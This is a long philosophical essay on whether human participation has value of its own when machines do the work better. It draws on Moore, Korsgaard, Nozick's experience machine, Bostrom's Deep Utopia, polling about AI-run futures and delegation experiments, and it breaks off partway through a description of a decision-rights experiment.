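# The Intrinsic Value of Human Participation When Machines Do the Work Better

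## What it means to value human participation for its own sake

Human participation means people doing work or making decisions themselves, so that the result depends on what they do. For most of history, people had little reason to ask what participation was worth apart from its results, because the results required people. Machines that do the work better can produce those results without them. Some people think humans should still govern, judge, work and create because taking part is good in itself, while others think it only ever mattered for its results.

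Someone who values human participation for its own sake thinks it matters that people make a decision, even after every effect on the results has been counted. Suppose a machine allocating a region's hospital beds would save 100 lives a year, while a board of doctors and local residents would save 97. Anyone who wants to keep the board has to justify three more deaths a year. Arguing that the machine could break down, or that the public could stop trusting the hospitals, would still be defending the board by its results.

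### Intrinsic and instrumental value

A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually we reach something that is good but not because of anything further, and that thing has intrinsic value. An instrumentalist about human participation thinks it is good only because of what it brings about.

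In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining that it exists entirely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. He meant this isolation test to guard against two mistakes, and each side of the argument over participation is prone to one of them. The first is to suppose that whatever people cannot do without must be good in itself. Human labour and judgement have always been indispensable, so their defenders have reason to be suspicious of their own conviction. The second is to suppose that if one part of a valuable whole is worthless alone, all the value must lie in the other parts. An instrumentalist makes this mistake by correctly observing that a hospital board is worth nothing without a hospital, then concluding that the board adds nothing to a hospital that has one.

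Participation does poorly on Moore's test if the test is read literally, because it is difficult to describe a universe that contained only a board's deliberations, with no beds and no patients. In *The Ideal*, Moore wrote that mainly personal affection and the appreciation of beauty would pass, and he included neither working nor governing.

But the test may be at fault. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published 1983) separates two contrasts that Moore conflated. One is between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it as a means. The other is between goodness a thing has in itself and goodness it gets from its relations to other things. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth. Yet nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the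 cold. They can value the coat for its own sake, on condition that it is useful. A region that refuses to exchange its board for a better machine is behaving like the coat's owner, and it can consistently admit that the board would be pointless if nobody fell ill.

Tucker disputes the example in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. He points out that if the coat is good because it is useful, and useful things are good because of what they lead to, then the coat is good because of something else. He thinks such objects have sentimental value. An instrumentalist could say the same of the board. The defender's best answer is probably to say instead that the whole state of affairs in which people look after their own sick, including the board, is good for its own sake. Tucker's argument leaves room for wholes that owe their value to their parts.

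The equal-results test compares two situations with the same results, one with the human role and one without, to see whether any reason for the role remains. Suppose two regions differ only in that a board of people allocates hospital beds in one and a machine allocates them in the other. Both regions save the same number of lives at the same cost, their patients are equally content, and their residents are equally happy and skilled. Someone who still finds a reason to prefer the region with the board has rejected instrumentalism.

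A patient might prefer a human board to a machine that gets equal results and still not value human participation for its own sake. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. The patient might likewise value the human board as a mark of respect.

Evidence that people want to take part does not by itself show that participation is valuable for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each rated nine tasks from a set of 45, which ranged from travel booking to emotional support. People who worried about losing personal fulfilment to automation wanted less of it, in a statistical model that also included their trust in the AI agent and the money they expected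 to save. In written answers, many were happy to let the AI do most of a task if they kept oversight or the final say. So the attachment to taking part is not simply distrust of the machine. But fulfilment is a result of participation, and an instrumentalist will count it as one. Valuing something for its own sake also does not make it valuable in that way. Langton's miser, for example, values money for its own sake and is foolish to do so. Some attachments have a debunking explanation, which accounts for why people value something without giving any reason to think it is valuable.

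### Weighing participation against results

A simple formula separates the question whether participation has value of its own from the question whether to keep it:

V = R + wP

The total value of an arrangement can be written as V = R + wP, where R is the value of its results, P is the extent of human participation, and w is the weight participation carries. P runs from 0 for no participation to 1 for a human board that decides everything. To value participation for its own sake is to hold that w is greater than zero. If R counts lives saved per year, full participation is worth having as long as it results in no more than w fewer lives saved per year.

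That claim is weak and settles very little about hospitals, because keeping the human role also requires wP to exceed the loss in results. If the board and the machine both save 100, the machine's total is 100 and the board's is 100 + w, so any positive weight favours the board. If the board saves 97, it wins only if w is above 3, and if it saves 60, w has to be above 40. A person who puts w at 5 will therefore keep the board at 97 and dismiss it at 60, while valuing participation the same in both cases.

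The loss from keeping the board also grows as the machine improves. If the board goes on saving 97 people a year while engineers improve the machine from 100 to 110, the loss rises from 3 lives a year to 13. It stops rising only when the machine saves everyone who could be saved. People may therefore give up one role after another even if w stays fixed and positive.

Now suppose the machine draws up the plan and the board amends it, saving 99 lives with P at one half (the figures are invented). The total is 99 + 0.5w, which is higher than the total for either the machine alone or the board alone if w is between 2 and 4. Much of the practical argument over human roles concerns compromises of this kind. The formula is of some use there, but using it requires a number for P, and nobody has a good way to measure how much participation there is in amending a machine's plan.

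R has to cover every effect of participation, including the board members' enjoyment of their work, and w has to exclude those effects. Otherwise the same satisfaction counts twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this kind of double counting with an example of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. Their total value is 60, but counting each pair as a further good raises it to 180.

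### Why adding may be the wrong model

Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic. His example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value, perhaps none, if nobody is aware of it. Awareness by itself also has little value, since people are often aware of dull things. But a person's awareness of the beautiful object is worth much more than the sum of the two.

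Participation could work like that. An achievement, a result reached through one's own difficult and competent effort, seems to be worth more than a result plus some effort lying beside it. One can write this into the formula with a term that multiplies results by participation:

V = R + wP + cRP

If w is zero and c is 0.04, full participation adds 4 to a board that saves 100 lives, 3.88 to one that saves 97 and 2.4 to one that saves 60. The board that saves 97 then scores 100.88, just ahead of the machine's 100, while the board that saves 60 scores 62.4, far behind. Participation on its own is worth nothing here, so the intrinsic claim in its simple form, w > 0, is false. Yet if the board and the machine each save 100 lives, there is still a reason to keep the board. Multiplying also fits better than adding with the common intuition that nobody gains much by taking part in work that fails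 or has no point.

Moore would have distrusted this formula as well. His remarks suggest that no general rule gives the value of a whole from the values of its parts, and that a whole is sometimes worth less than their sum. Franz Brentano, whom some credit with noticing organic wholes before Moore, thought pleasure good but malicious pleasure bad. Similarly, a board that enjoys its power over the sick may be worse than no board. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain goods cannot be measured on a common scale. In that case there is no number w, and "how many lives is participation worth?" has no answer even in principle, though the board's members would still have to choose.

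The same chapter of Moore's also distinguishes a means to a good from a part of it, which matters more for the later argument than the arithmetic does. Both can be necessary, but a means can be replaced without losing anything of value if the good is achieved some other way, whereas the good itself cannot exist without its parts. Human bed allocation seems to be a means, because a life saved is the same life whoever assigned the bed. A family nursing its own grandmother may be different. A machine might nurse her just as well and keep her just as comfortable, but her family would no longer be looking after her, and if their doing so was part of what was good, no improvement in the machine could replace it. Many disputes about participation are about whether a given human role is a means or a part, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on every fact about results.

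### Good for whom?

*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a philosophy blog post, asks on whose behalf a reason counts, which the phrase "for its own sake" leaves open. For participation there are three possible answers, and they justify different things.

Taking part may make a person's life go better, even if it adds no pleasure, because it lets them exercise agency, the capacity to form aims and act on them so that their choices make a difference. That benefit to the person does not imply that the world is better for it. Health can be good for a villain without its being good that he is healthy. This is a weak defence of the hospital board, since three patients a year would be lost so that a dozen members could enrich their lives. It is much stronger when the person who takes part also bears the loss, as with someone who prefers to cook a worse dinner than the machine would.

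Alternatively, the people affected may have a claim to human participation. Patients, on this view, are entitled to have the decision made by someone who can answer to them as one person to another. Such a claim is closer to Kant than to Moore, because it concerns how to treat people and is hard to count as a quantity in a sum. The holder can also waive a claim, which is not true of a quantity. Patients might well do so if they learned that having a human board leads to three more deaths among them each year. If half waive the claim and half refuse, adding up values will not settle what to do.

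The boldest version is that participation makes the world better whether or not anyone benefits. Nobody can waive a good of that kind, so only this version could support keeping the board against the wishes of both its members and its patients. It is also the hardest version to believe when people die as a result of human participation. Its defenders can point out that lists of intrinsic goods often include something close to participation. William Frankena's list, one of the longest, includes cooperation, self-expression, freedom, and "power and experiences of achievement". An instrumentalist could reply that Frankena's wording refers to "experiences", and a machine could perhaps supply the experience without the achievement.

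*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) remarks that people might not want AI to replace human participation in decisions completely, even if the AI were robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the interests of the people it served. One could accept this on any of the three grounds, but the choice among them matters once replacing people would save lives.

### Reasons that depend on results

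Most arguments people give for keeping humans involved are about results, and some are very strong. Suppose the machine saves 100 lives in a normal year but fails completely one year in twenty, and that with no practised board to take over, only 30 people survive in that year. Its average is 96.5, so the board, at 97, does better even if w is zero. Maintaining human skills is insurance against the machine failing, and its value falls to zero as the machine approaches perfect reliability.

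*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, July 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to sort such reasons. It sets out to explain why human participation might persist however capable AI becomes, and it begins with technical reasons. AI systems make errors, and people contribute things the systems lack. In developing a new food, for example, an AI can propose promising recipes while people taste the results. Fourati and colleagues do not expect these reasons to last, since machines may acquire the missing abilities or provide the same benefit in another way.

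The "normative or developmental" grounds that Fourati and colleagues list are a mixture. A student works through a proof to become able to do proofs, and that ability is a result, even though it is in the student rather than on the page. A physician reviews an AI's recommended treatment because the physician remains responsible for it. Under the equal-results test, this reason could be either of two things. If review matters because it catches mistakes, the reason is instrumental and will fade as machines improve. If it matters because a patient is entitled to a responsible person, it is a claim of the people affected, which better machines do not weaken. Fourati and colleagues list these grounds as persisting, but they assume that people will continue to value participation, which an instrumentalist disputes.

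Fourati and colleagues put most weight on what they call emergence. In some tasks nobody knows at the outset what would count as success, and people form the standard as they react to what the machine produces. A user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises she wants a warm neighbourhood café. An obvious objection is that a good enough AI would predict this and draw the café at once. Fourati and colleagues reply that she might reject it, since she has not made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the AI adds an explanation that wins her over, the explanation has replaced the comparisons, so the process is shorter but still takes place.

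The reply shows that a person's aims can depend on her taking part in forming them, but not that her taking part is valuable for its own sake. The paper explicitly states that emergence would hold even if people no longer valued participation. Emergence may also require very little of people. In the paper's model, exact prediction of a person's changing aims becomes exponentially less likely with each round of interaction, but this is less troubling if an approximate prediction would be good enough for her.

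In the hospital case, emergence brings out that somebody chose "lives saved" as the standard, over years of life, say, or priority for the young, which the numbers don't show. People may need to go on making that choice even if they never assign another bed. They would then have mostly human control, the power to set, stop or reverse what is done, whoever carries it out. People can easily have this control without participating. For example, a region could keep an off switch and a yearly vote on priorities and leave every allocation to the machine.

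How strongly the results-based reasons for human participation still apply depends on what machines can do. At the end of 2026, AI systems carry out long software projects with limited supervision, contribute to scientific discovery, and have proved theorems that were open for decades. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes ordinary project work alongside such systems. Participants judged that 151 of 455 completed AI-assisted tasks, a third, would have been infeasible without AI. People still made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of decisions about methods, but for methods the most common pattern was that the AI proposed an option and a human selected it, much like the board that amends a machine's plan. We can't tell from these figures whether people made the final choice because they chose better or because they wanted to make it.

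### The instrumentalist's case

An instrumentalist can count every benefit of taking part, including pleasure, skill, pride, public trust and protection against error. She can also want strong human control as a safeguard. She has no objection to people running hospitals, or anything else, because they enjoy it, as long as no one dies as a result. She claims that once R includes all of this, there is nothing left for w to measure.

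She first argues that if a series of steps is valuable only for its final result, a shorter route to that result loses nothing, and a machine that saves the same patients without a board is a shorter route. She then addresses the conviction that something is lost all the same. People acquired it in a world where taking part was the only way to get anything done, and where those who stopped usually ended up poor or at somebody's mercy. They therefore cannot tell from that conviction whether participation is good in itself or was simply always indispensable, and confusing the two is the first of the mistakes Moore warned about. Finally, she can concede a small positive w and still win most of the practical disputes, because w stays fixed while the loss grows, and because the people who bear the loss are often not the people who enjoy the participation.

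Her opponent can answer that every chain of reasons ends in something that "just is" good, and that the goodness of pleasure or of longer life rests on conviction too. If arising in hard circumstances discredits one conviction, the instrumentalist needs to explain why it doesn't discredit the others. This reply is fair, but it only puts the two sides on an equal footing and gives no positive reason to think w is above zero.

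She must also be indifferent at 100 against 100, which is more awkward for her. This is easy to accept for one hospital, but her indifference extends to every school, workshop, court and parliament, and in the end to a handover, in which people deliberately give an AI system final authority over how society is run. Treating w as a constant makes these look like the same small question repeated. They may be different questions, because losing the last role could harm people a great deal even if losing one among thousands does almost no harm.

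## The experience machine and a life with nothing left to do

Hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, is the most direct argument for instrumentalism. If only pleasure counts, taking part has no value of its own, and w in the formula V = R + wP is zero. The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience on request. It is a much weaker argument for the stronger claim that people should do things themselves, though it seems to support that claim too.

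### Nozick's offer

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you thought and felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, live through them without knowing about the tank, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside, and Nozick told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines. In 1989 he changed the offer to a lifetime on the machine. He asked whether this would be the very best life, not just whether it would be better than a life of torture.

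Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, they want to be able to reach something deeper than a reality built by other people.

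The experience machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, so plugging in would be best if pleasure were all that was good for us. If refusing is right, then hedonism is false. Most people refuse, but that does not prove they are right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that contact with reality matters to so many people because it is valuable, unless something else explains their preference better. Even if this inference works, it shows only that something besides experience matters. That could be knowing the truth or having real friends, neither of which requires doing much.

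Nozick saw the gap and imagined two more machines. A transformation machine would make you as brave or witty as you liked before you plugged in. A result machine would produce in the world whatever you would have produced yourself. The novel would exist and people would enjoy it, but you would not have written it. This is the equal-results test applied to a single life, but Nozick hardly argued the case. He found it disturbing that such machines would be living our lives for us, and he suggested that people want to live, "an active verb", in contact with reality. He asked in brackets why they want to do things rather than merely experience them, but did not answer. In his 1989 version, he does say that people want to alter reality and choose freely, but his most persuasive example is a happy person whose friends, partner and children are all deceiving him. That example is about truth rather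 than activity, since the victim may be as active as anyone.

Some philosophers would object at an earlier step. Kraut (2024) prefers to say that a sense of accomplishment, rather than accomplishment itself, makes a life go well, because the sense is an experience and accomplishment need not be. He says the same of feeling loved, as opposed to love itself. This view doesn't require hedonism, since such experiences may be good for reasons beyond the pleasure they give, but the experience machine could still supply all of them.

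### Telling people they are already inside

Most people refuse Nozick's offer. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the original version to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in, according to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017). But the others may have refused only because they already lived outside the machine. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking instead whether people would leave a machine they were already in.

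Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the experience machine on undergraduates by asking them to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a computer program and being offered the chance to unplug. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of students who were told nothing about their real lives chose reality, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only 24 students received each version, as Weijers (2018) notes in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the difference between the first group and the Monaco group is one student.

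De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current state of things just because it is current. This bias would lead people to stay wherever they started, whether inside the machine or outside it. He concluded that refusing Nozick's offer is not evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also names risk aversion as an influence.

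His data do not support so strong a conclusion. If attachment to the familiar explained everything, reversing the offer should have roughly reversed the answers, and about 16% of the students should have asked to leave. More than half of the first group did, though nobody had promised them a better life outside. The comparison is rough because the groups were tiny and the two stories differ in other ways, but status quo bias seems to be only part of the explanation.

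In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers objected that the reversed stories suffer from status quo bias too. He wrote a version about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Weijers asked 82 people what Boris should do for his own good, and 54.5% chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. By Weijers's breakdown, 16 of those points came from removing irrelevant features from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from dividing Boris's past evenly between the machine and reality. Only the last 12 isolate status quo bias, although people are probably less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. The irrelevant features mattered because a third of those who refused Nozick's machine had ignored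 his stipulations, for example by worrying that it would break down.

The large majority who reject Nozick's machine therefore overstates how much people value reality. Even in the corrected figure, 45.5% wanted reality for Boris although he would have enjoyed the machine far more, which is still evidence against hedonism. Rowland adds that those who chose the machine need not be hedonists. They may value reality but value a large gain in pleasure more, which would explain why so few of de Brigard's students chose prison and so many chose Monaco. In the terms of the hospital case, they would give reality a positive weight, but too little to outweigh the lost pleasure.

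Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in the experience machine or in real life, so that choosing real life would not mean giving up happiness. Seventy-three chose real life. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

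The freebie problem, as the encyclopedia calls it, is a deeper difficulty that would remain even with a third box to tick. Nobody should be completely certain of hedonism, so if two lives are equally pleasant, a person who picks the real one loses nothing and might gain something. The equal-results test has the same weakness. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that human boards have value of their own should prefer the human board if both options would save 100 lives. We learn almost nothing from her preference about how many lives she would give up to keep that board.

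It is also unclear what people want when they say they want reality, though company seems to be a large part of it. Weijers later asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all accepted machines of their own, 68% said yes. Much of the first group's resistance apparently came from attachment to particular people, which has little to do with effort.

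A 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven fits Nozick's first reason better. It found that 29% of people would use the machine and 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, but 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities. People seem much readier to accept help with doing things than a substitute for doing them. A hedonist could reply that capable people generally enjoy themselves more.

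### When the world is real but needs nothing from us

The experience machine takes away doing, results and contact with reality. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) takes away only the need for effort. He supposes that people build superintelligence safely, use it well and reach what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. The food and the neighbours are real, and people can do as they like, but whatever they do, a machine could have done it better.

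People lose paid work first, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. He thinks a society could cope with this by teaching people to live well at leisure, through the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation. In a review of the book, the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) highlights his two reassuring precedents: retired people and children mostly do not work, and few people regard either group as failures.

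People do many leisure activities for their results, however. Many exercise to be fit, but in Bostrom's world tiny robots could condition their bodies overnight. Others study to know things, but an AI could edit the knowledge directly into their brains. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom repeatedly finds that pastimes people think of as valuable in themselves lose much of their appeal once nobody needs the outcome. A runner would still have a reason to go out if she likes being on the hills at dawn, but not if she runs only for the health of her heart.

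Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could make even parents redundant by building a perfect substitute, and he calls redundancy that extends this far "deep redundancy". The Independent quotes him as saying that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". If so, taking part would benefit the parent but harm the child, which is harder to defend than cooking yourself a worse dinner, unless the child has some claim to its own parents that an equally loving machine could not satisfy.

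Bostrom thinks several kinds of purpose would survive even if machines did all the work better. Parents want the picture their own child drew for them, so a better picture by someone else is no replacement. People could also have what he calls artificial purpose. An AI could design difficult tasks that use people's abilities to the full, much as games do now. The stakes may not need to be high, since, as Kirkus Reviews reports Bostrom observing, more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease. Where a life did lack purpose, Bostrom thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for it.

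Bostrom also responds to Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life, on which such lives would lack meaning. Metz holds that a meaningful life includes directing oneself towards the good in a way that actually produces something of value. In a review that shares the book's title, *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom concedes people could not do this if their efforts were wholly redundant. Bostrom then asks why it would not be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them, which they would have more opportunity to do in his utopia than in the present world.

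He may have conceded too much. A woman who grows beans in a world of perfect farm machines still feeds her neighbours. Her effort is redundant in the sense that a machine would have grown the beans if she had not, but it is still useful. This distinction matters for anyone who uses Korsgaard's mink coat example to defend participation. If people can value an activity for its own sake only if it is useful, and redundancy makes it useless, then that value disappears in Bostrom's world. But the value can survive there if the activity only has to produce its intended result. The machines would then have to be kept from growing the beans themselves, so that the crop depends on her.

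Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never says how to weigh lost meaning against gained pleasure. Without that, a reader can accept every argument in the book and still not know whether the utopia is worth having.

### No longer the main characters

In *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about humans being overshadowed by superintelligent machines, not about boredom or pointlessness. His example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people have no use for money because production exceeds any reasonable demand. Artificial intelligences called Minds, far cleverer than any human, run nearly everything, mostly kindly. Yudkowsky asks whether people who already had health, long life and the prospect of further growth would want new superintelligences on their own playing field, or would rather "stay on as the main characters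 in the story of intelligent life".

The essay follows an earlier one about building powerful AI that is not conscious, and reading the two together makes Yudkowsky's objection clearer. An unconscious machine could do as much for people as the Minds do, which would make human effort just as redundant, but no greater person would stand above them. His complaint is therefore about humanity's place, which is a separate problem from having nothing useful to do. People might still be minor characters even if the Minds badly needed them to run errands.

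An instrumentalist will call this a concern about rank. Most people in history had a small part in civilisation and no say in its direction, and many of them had good lives. One could reply that the people who set the direction were human, though it is hard to see what a medieval farm labourer gained from that. If something of value would be lost when the Minds took over, the loss would probably be to humanity as a whole, or to the world, rather than to anyone in particular. This is therefore the boldest of the three versions of the intrinsic claim, and many people would say they do not mind whether humans have the central role.

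### Why people might prize agency anyway

All these objections to a carefree life depend at some point on a feeling that it would be hollow. Instrumentalists try to debunk that feeling by tracing it to a past in which people who did not act for themselves usually suffered as a result.

Working out whether each effort would be worthwhile was slow and easy to get wrong, so people who simply liked doing things had an advantage. They probably left more children, and some of those children inherited the liking. Parents and employers also praised it, and each child learned it because trying things tended to bring rewards. Tastes that form this way persist after they stop being useful, just as people still crave sugar where there is far too much of it. People would therefore feel that a life without agency was hollow whether or not agency had value of its own, so the feeling is not evidence that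 it does.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two narrower arguments about the experience machine. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality, so pleasure still guides people who refuse the machine. His argument requires that pleasure alone ultimately motivates people, and refusing the machine looks like a counterexample. Sharon Hewitt argued in 2009 that people cannot see where their judgements about the machine come from, so they should not treat those judgements as direct evidence of what is valuable. Her argument does not depend on a theory of motivation and is harder to answer.

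Even if the general explanation is correct, it establishes less than instrumentalists need. Suppose someone who sets the feeling aside gives agency a 30% chance of having value of its own. If people would be 90% likely to have the feeling whether or not agency has that value, the feeling should leave her at 30%. She has lost a piece of evidence for w > 0 without gaining any for w = 0. To lower her estimate below 30%, the instrumentalist needs a separate argument that 30% was too high.

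The same evolutionary explanation would also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Eating is pleasant because creatures that enjoyed it were more likely to survive, and they would have come to regard pleasure as good whether or not it was. The instrumentalist can answer that we feel the badness of a toothache directly and don't infer it from a general conviction about toothaches, whereas making a difference to the world is not a feeling. This does seem to give pleasure the stronger claim. But hedonism also holds that nothing else is good, and feeling that pleasure is good doesn't establish that. Nor does anyone feel a stranger's pleasure, so the conviction that strangers matter has to come from somewhere else, and evolution may have shaped that conviction too.

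Nozick could answer the debunker with his 1989 claim that connection with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. On this account, people value acting for themselves because they have done so and found it good. That could be true, but he offered no way to distinguish it from the debunker's account, which explains the same feeling with fewer assumptions.

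Evidence from people who already have nothing they must do, such as retired people and heirs, is unlikely to settle the question, because the debunker can explain either result. If they keep looking for ways to be useful, she will say that the feeling has lasted longer than the benefits of being useful. If they lose interest, she will say that they valued being useful only for those benefits.

Bostrom supposes that human nature would become fully malleable. In that case, a pill could remove the wish to matter and leave everything else alone. If that wish is only a leftover from hard times, the pill would cure a minor ailment. But if someone fully understood where the wish came from and still refused the pill, that would show the wish can survive the explanation. A debunker would reply that the wish itself caused the refusal, and beyond this point neither side could probably persuade the other.

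### What Americans said about AI utopias

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, a representative sample of adults, about futures that AI companies hold out as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose a world without work | 65% (20% welcome it, 15% are unsure) |
| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
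| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) reports that two thirds of respondents rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", free of material worries but with little role or control. Koenfucius connects this answer with Nozick's experience machine, and also reports that six in ten rejected a superintelligence that was benevolent and prevented harm.

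The comparison with Nozick is fair, and the poll has some of the same problems. Each of these futures would replace the world the respondents live in, so status quo bias favours rejection every time, as it did when 84% refused Nozick's offer. Some respondents will also have doubted the premise. If a third of the 65% who opposed a world without work did so because they doubted they would have enough to live on, excluding them would reduce the opposition to about 43%, still more than twice the 20% who welcomed such a world. The one-third figure comes from Weijers's students, however, and nobody knows whether it applies to these respondents.

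The poll is also much further from an equal-results test than Rowland's survey is. Teslo's explanation of the answers is that people sense they would lose control, and with it the leverage their labour now gives them. This is an excellent but entirely instrumental reason to object. Money matters too. The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, based on a separate Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans, found a belief that everyone should share broadly and equally in the gains from AI. Someone who expects to be poor or powerless can reject such a future without valuing participation for its own sake.

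The pet-dogs question is better than Rowland's in one respect. People can have comfort only by giving up a role, so anyone who refuses gives up the comfort, which avoids the freebie problem. But few people like being compared to a dog, and the comparison may have put some of them off the comfortable life. Asking about a whole society also invites people to judge what is moral as well as what is good for a person. Kelly Inglis found something similar in 2021, when she asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave pure pleasure. Only 5.3% thought it a good future to aim for.

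The pollster has critics too. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, called an earlier Blue Rose report on AI a messaging document for the Democratic Party, citing a final slide about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". The November figures may still be right, and other surveys agree with part of them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that people still preferred humans to make consequential decisions even though 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the preference. The stop-button result is more doubtful, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

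Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to be careful with first reactions. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he argues that a truly better future would make present-day people uncomfortable because it was better. The point is sound, but people could use it to defend any future, including a terrible one. Reversing the question, as de Brigard did, would be more informative. Blue Rose could ask people to imagine that nobody had needed to work for a century, and then ask whether they would bring jobs back so that people could be useful again. For children the answer is already fairly clear, since hardly anyone who opposes a world without work wants to send ten-year-olds back to the mills.

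## Experiments that put a price on deciding for oneself

People give up nothing when they tell a pollster that humans should make all the major decisions, so the Blue Rose poll does not measure what they would give up to keep making them. Economists have tried to measure this in the laboratory by charging people small sums for the right to decide.

These experiments have to account for the practical reasons people usually have for wanting control. An employer who lets a manager choose the next project may get one that suits the manager rather than her, or one the manager doesn't work hard on. If she refuses to delegate, she may only be protecting her profits. An experimenter therefore needs to know what she expects to get from deciding and from delegating, and whether she would still pay to decide after accounting for the difference.

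### The delegation game

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a game for two people, a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to choose between two risky projects. One usually pays the principal a little more, and the other usually pays the agent a little more. Whoever chooses the project also picks and pays for an effort level, up to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

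Both players write down the project and effort they would choose, before they know who will decide. The principal also writes down a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent's effort reaches it, the agent's plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the principal's does. Because she sets the minimum without seeing the agent's effort, her best choice is the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. With a higher minimum, she would sometimes keep a decision she would rather delegate, and with a lower one, she would sometimes lose a decision she wanted to keep.

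The experimenters then turned her answers into two lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and odds of her own plan. The delegation lottery had those she would face if the agent chose his favourite project and only just met her minimum. Later in the session she stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. Neither lottery involved a right to decide, and she did not know that her own answers had produced them.

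If she cared only about payoffs, she would value the two lotteries equally, since she was indifferent between the situations they copy. If she values the delegation lottery more, the right to decide must have been making up the difference. Her premium for deciding is therefore

premium = value of delegation lottery − value of control lottery

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan. In one of their games, the principal gets 220 points if her own project succeeds, 190 if the agent's succeeds and 100 if the chosen project fails. Suppose she plans an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points, and sets the agent's minimum at 60. Her two lotteries are then:

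| Lottery | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 195 | 75 | 50% | 135 |
| Delegation | 190 | 100 | 60% | 154 |

If she values each lottery at its average, her premium is 19 points. If she cared only about points, she would delegate to any agent with an effort of 39 or more, because his project would already be worth 135 points to her. When an agent's effort is between 39 and 60, she keeps the decision even though delegating would earn her more points on average.

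Real participants may dislike risk, so the experimenters asked them to value each lottery instead of calculating its average payout. Each lottery also paid a second participant what the agent would have received, so that any generosity towards the agent would affect both the original choice and the valuations.

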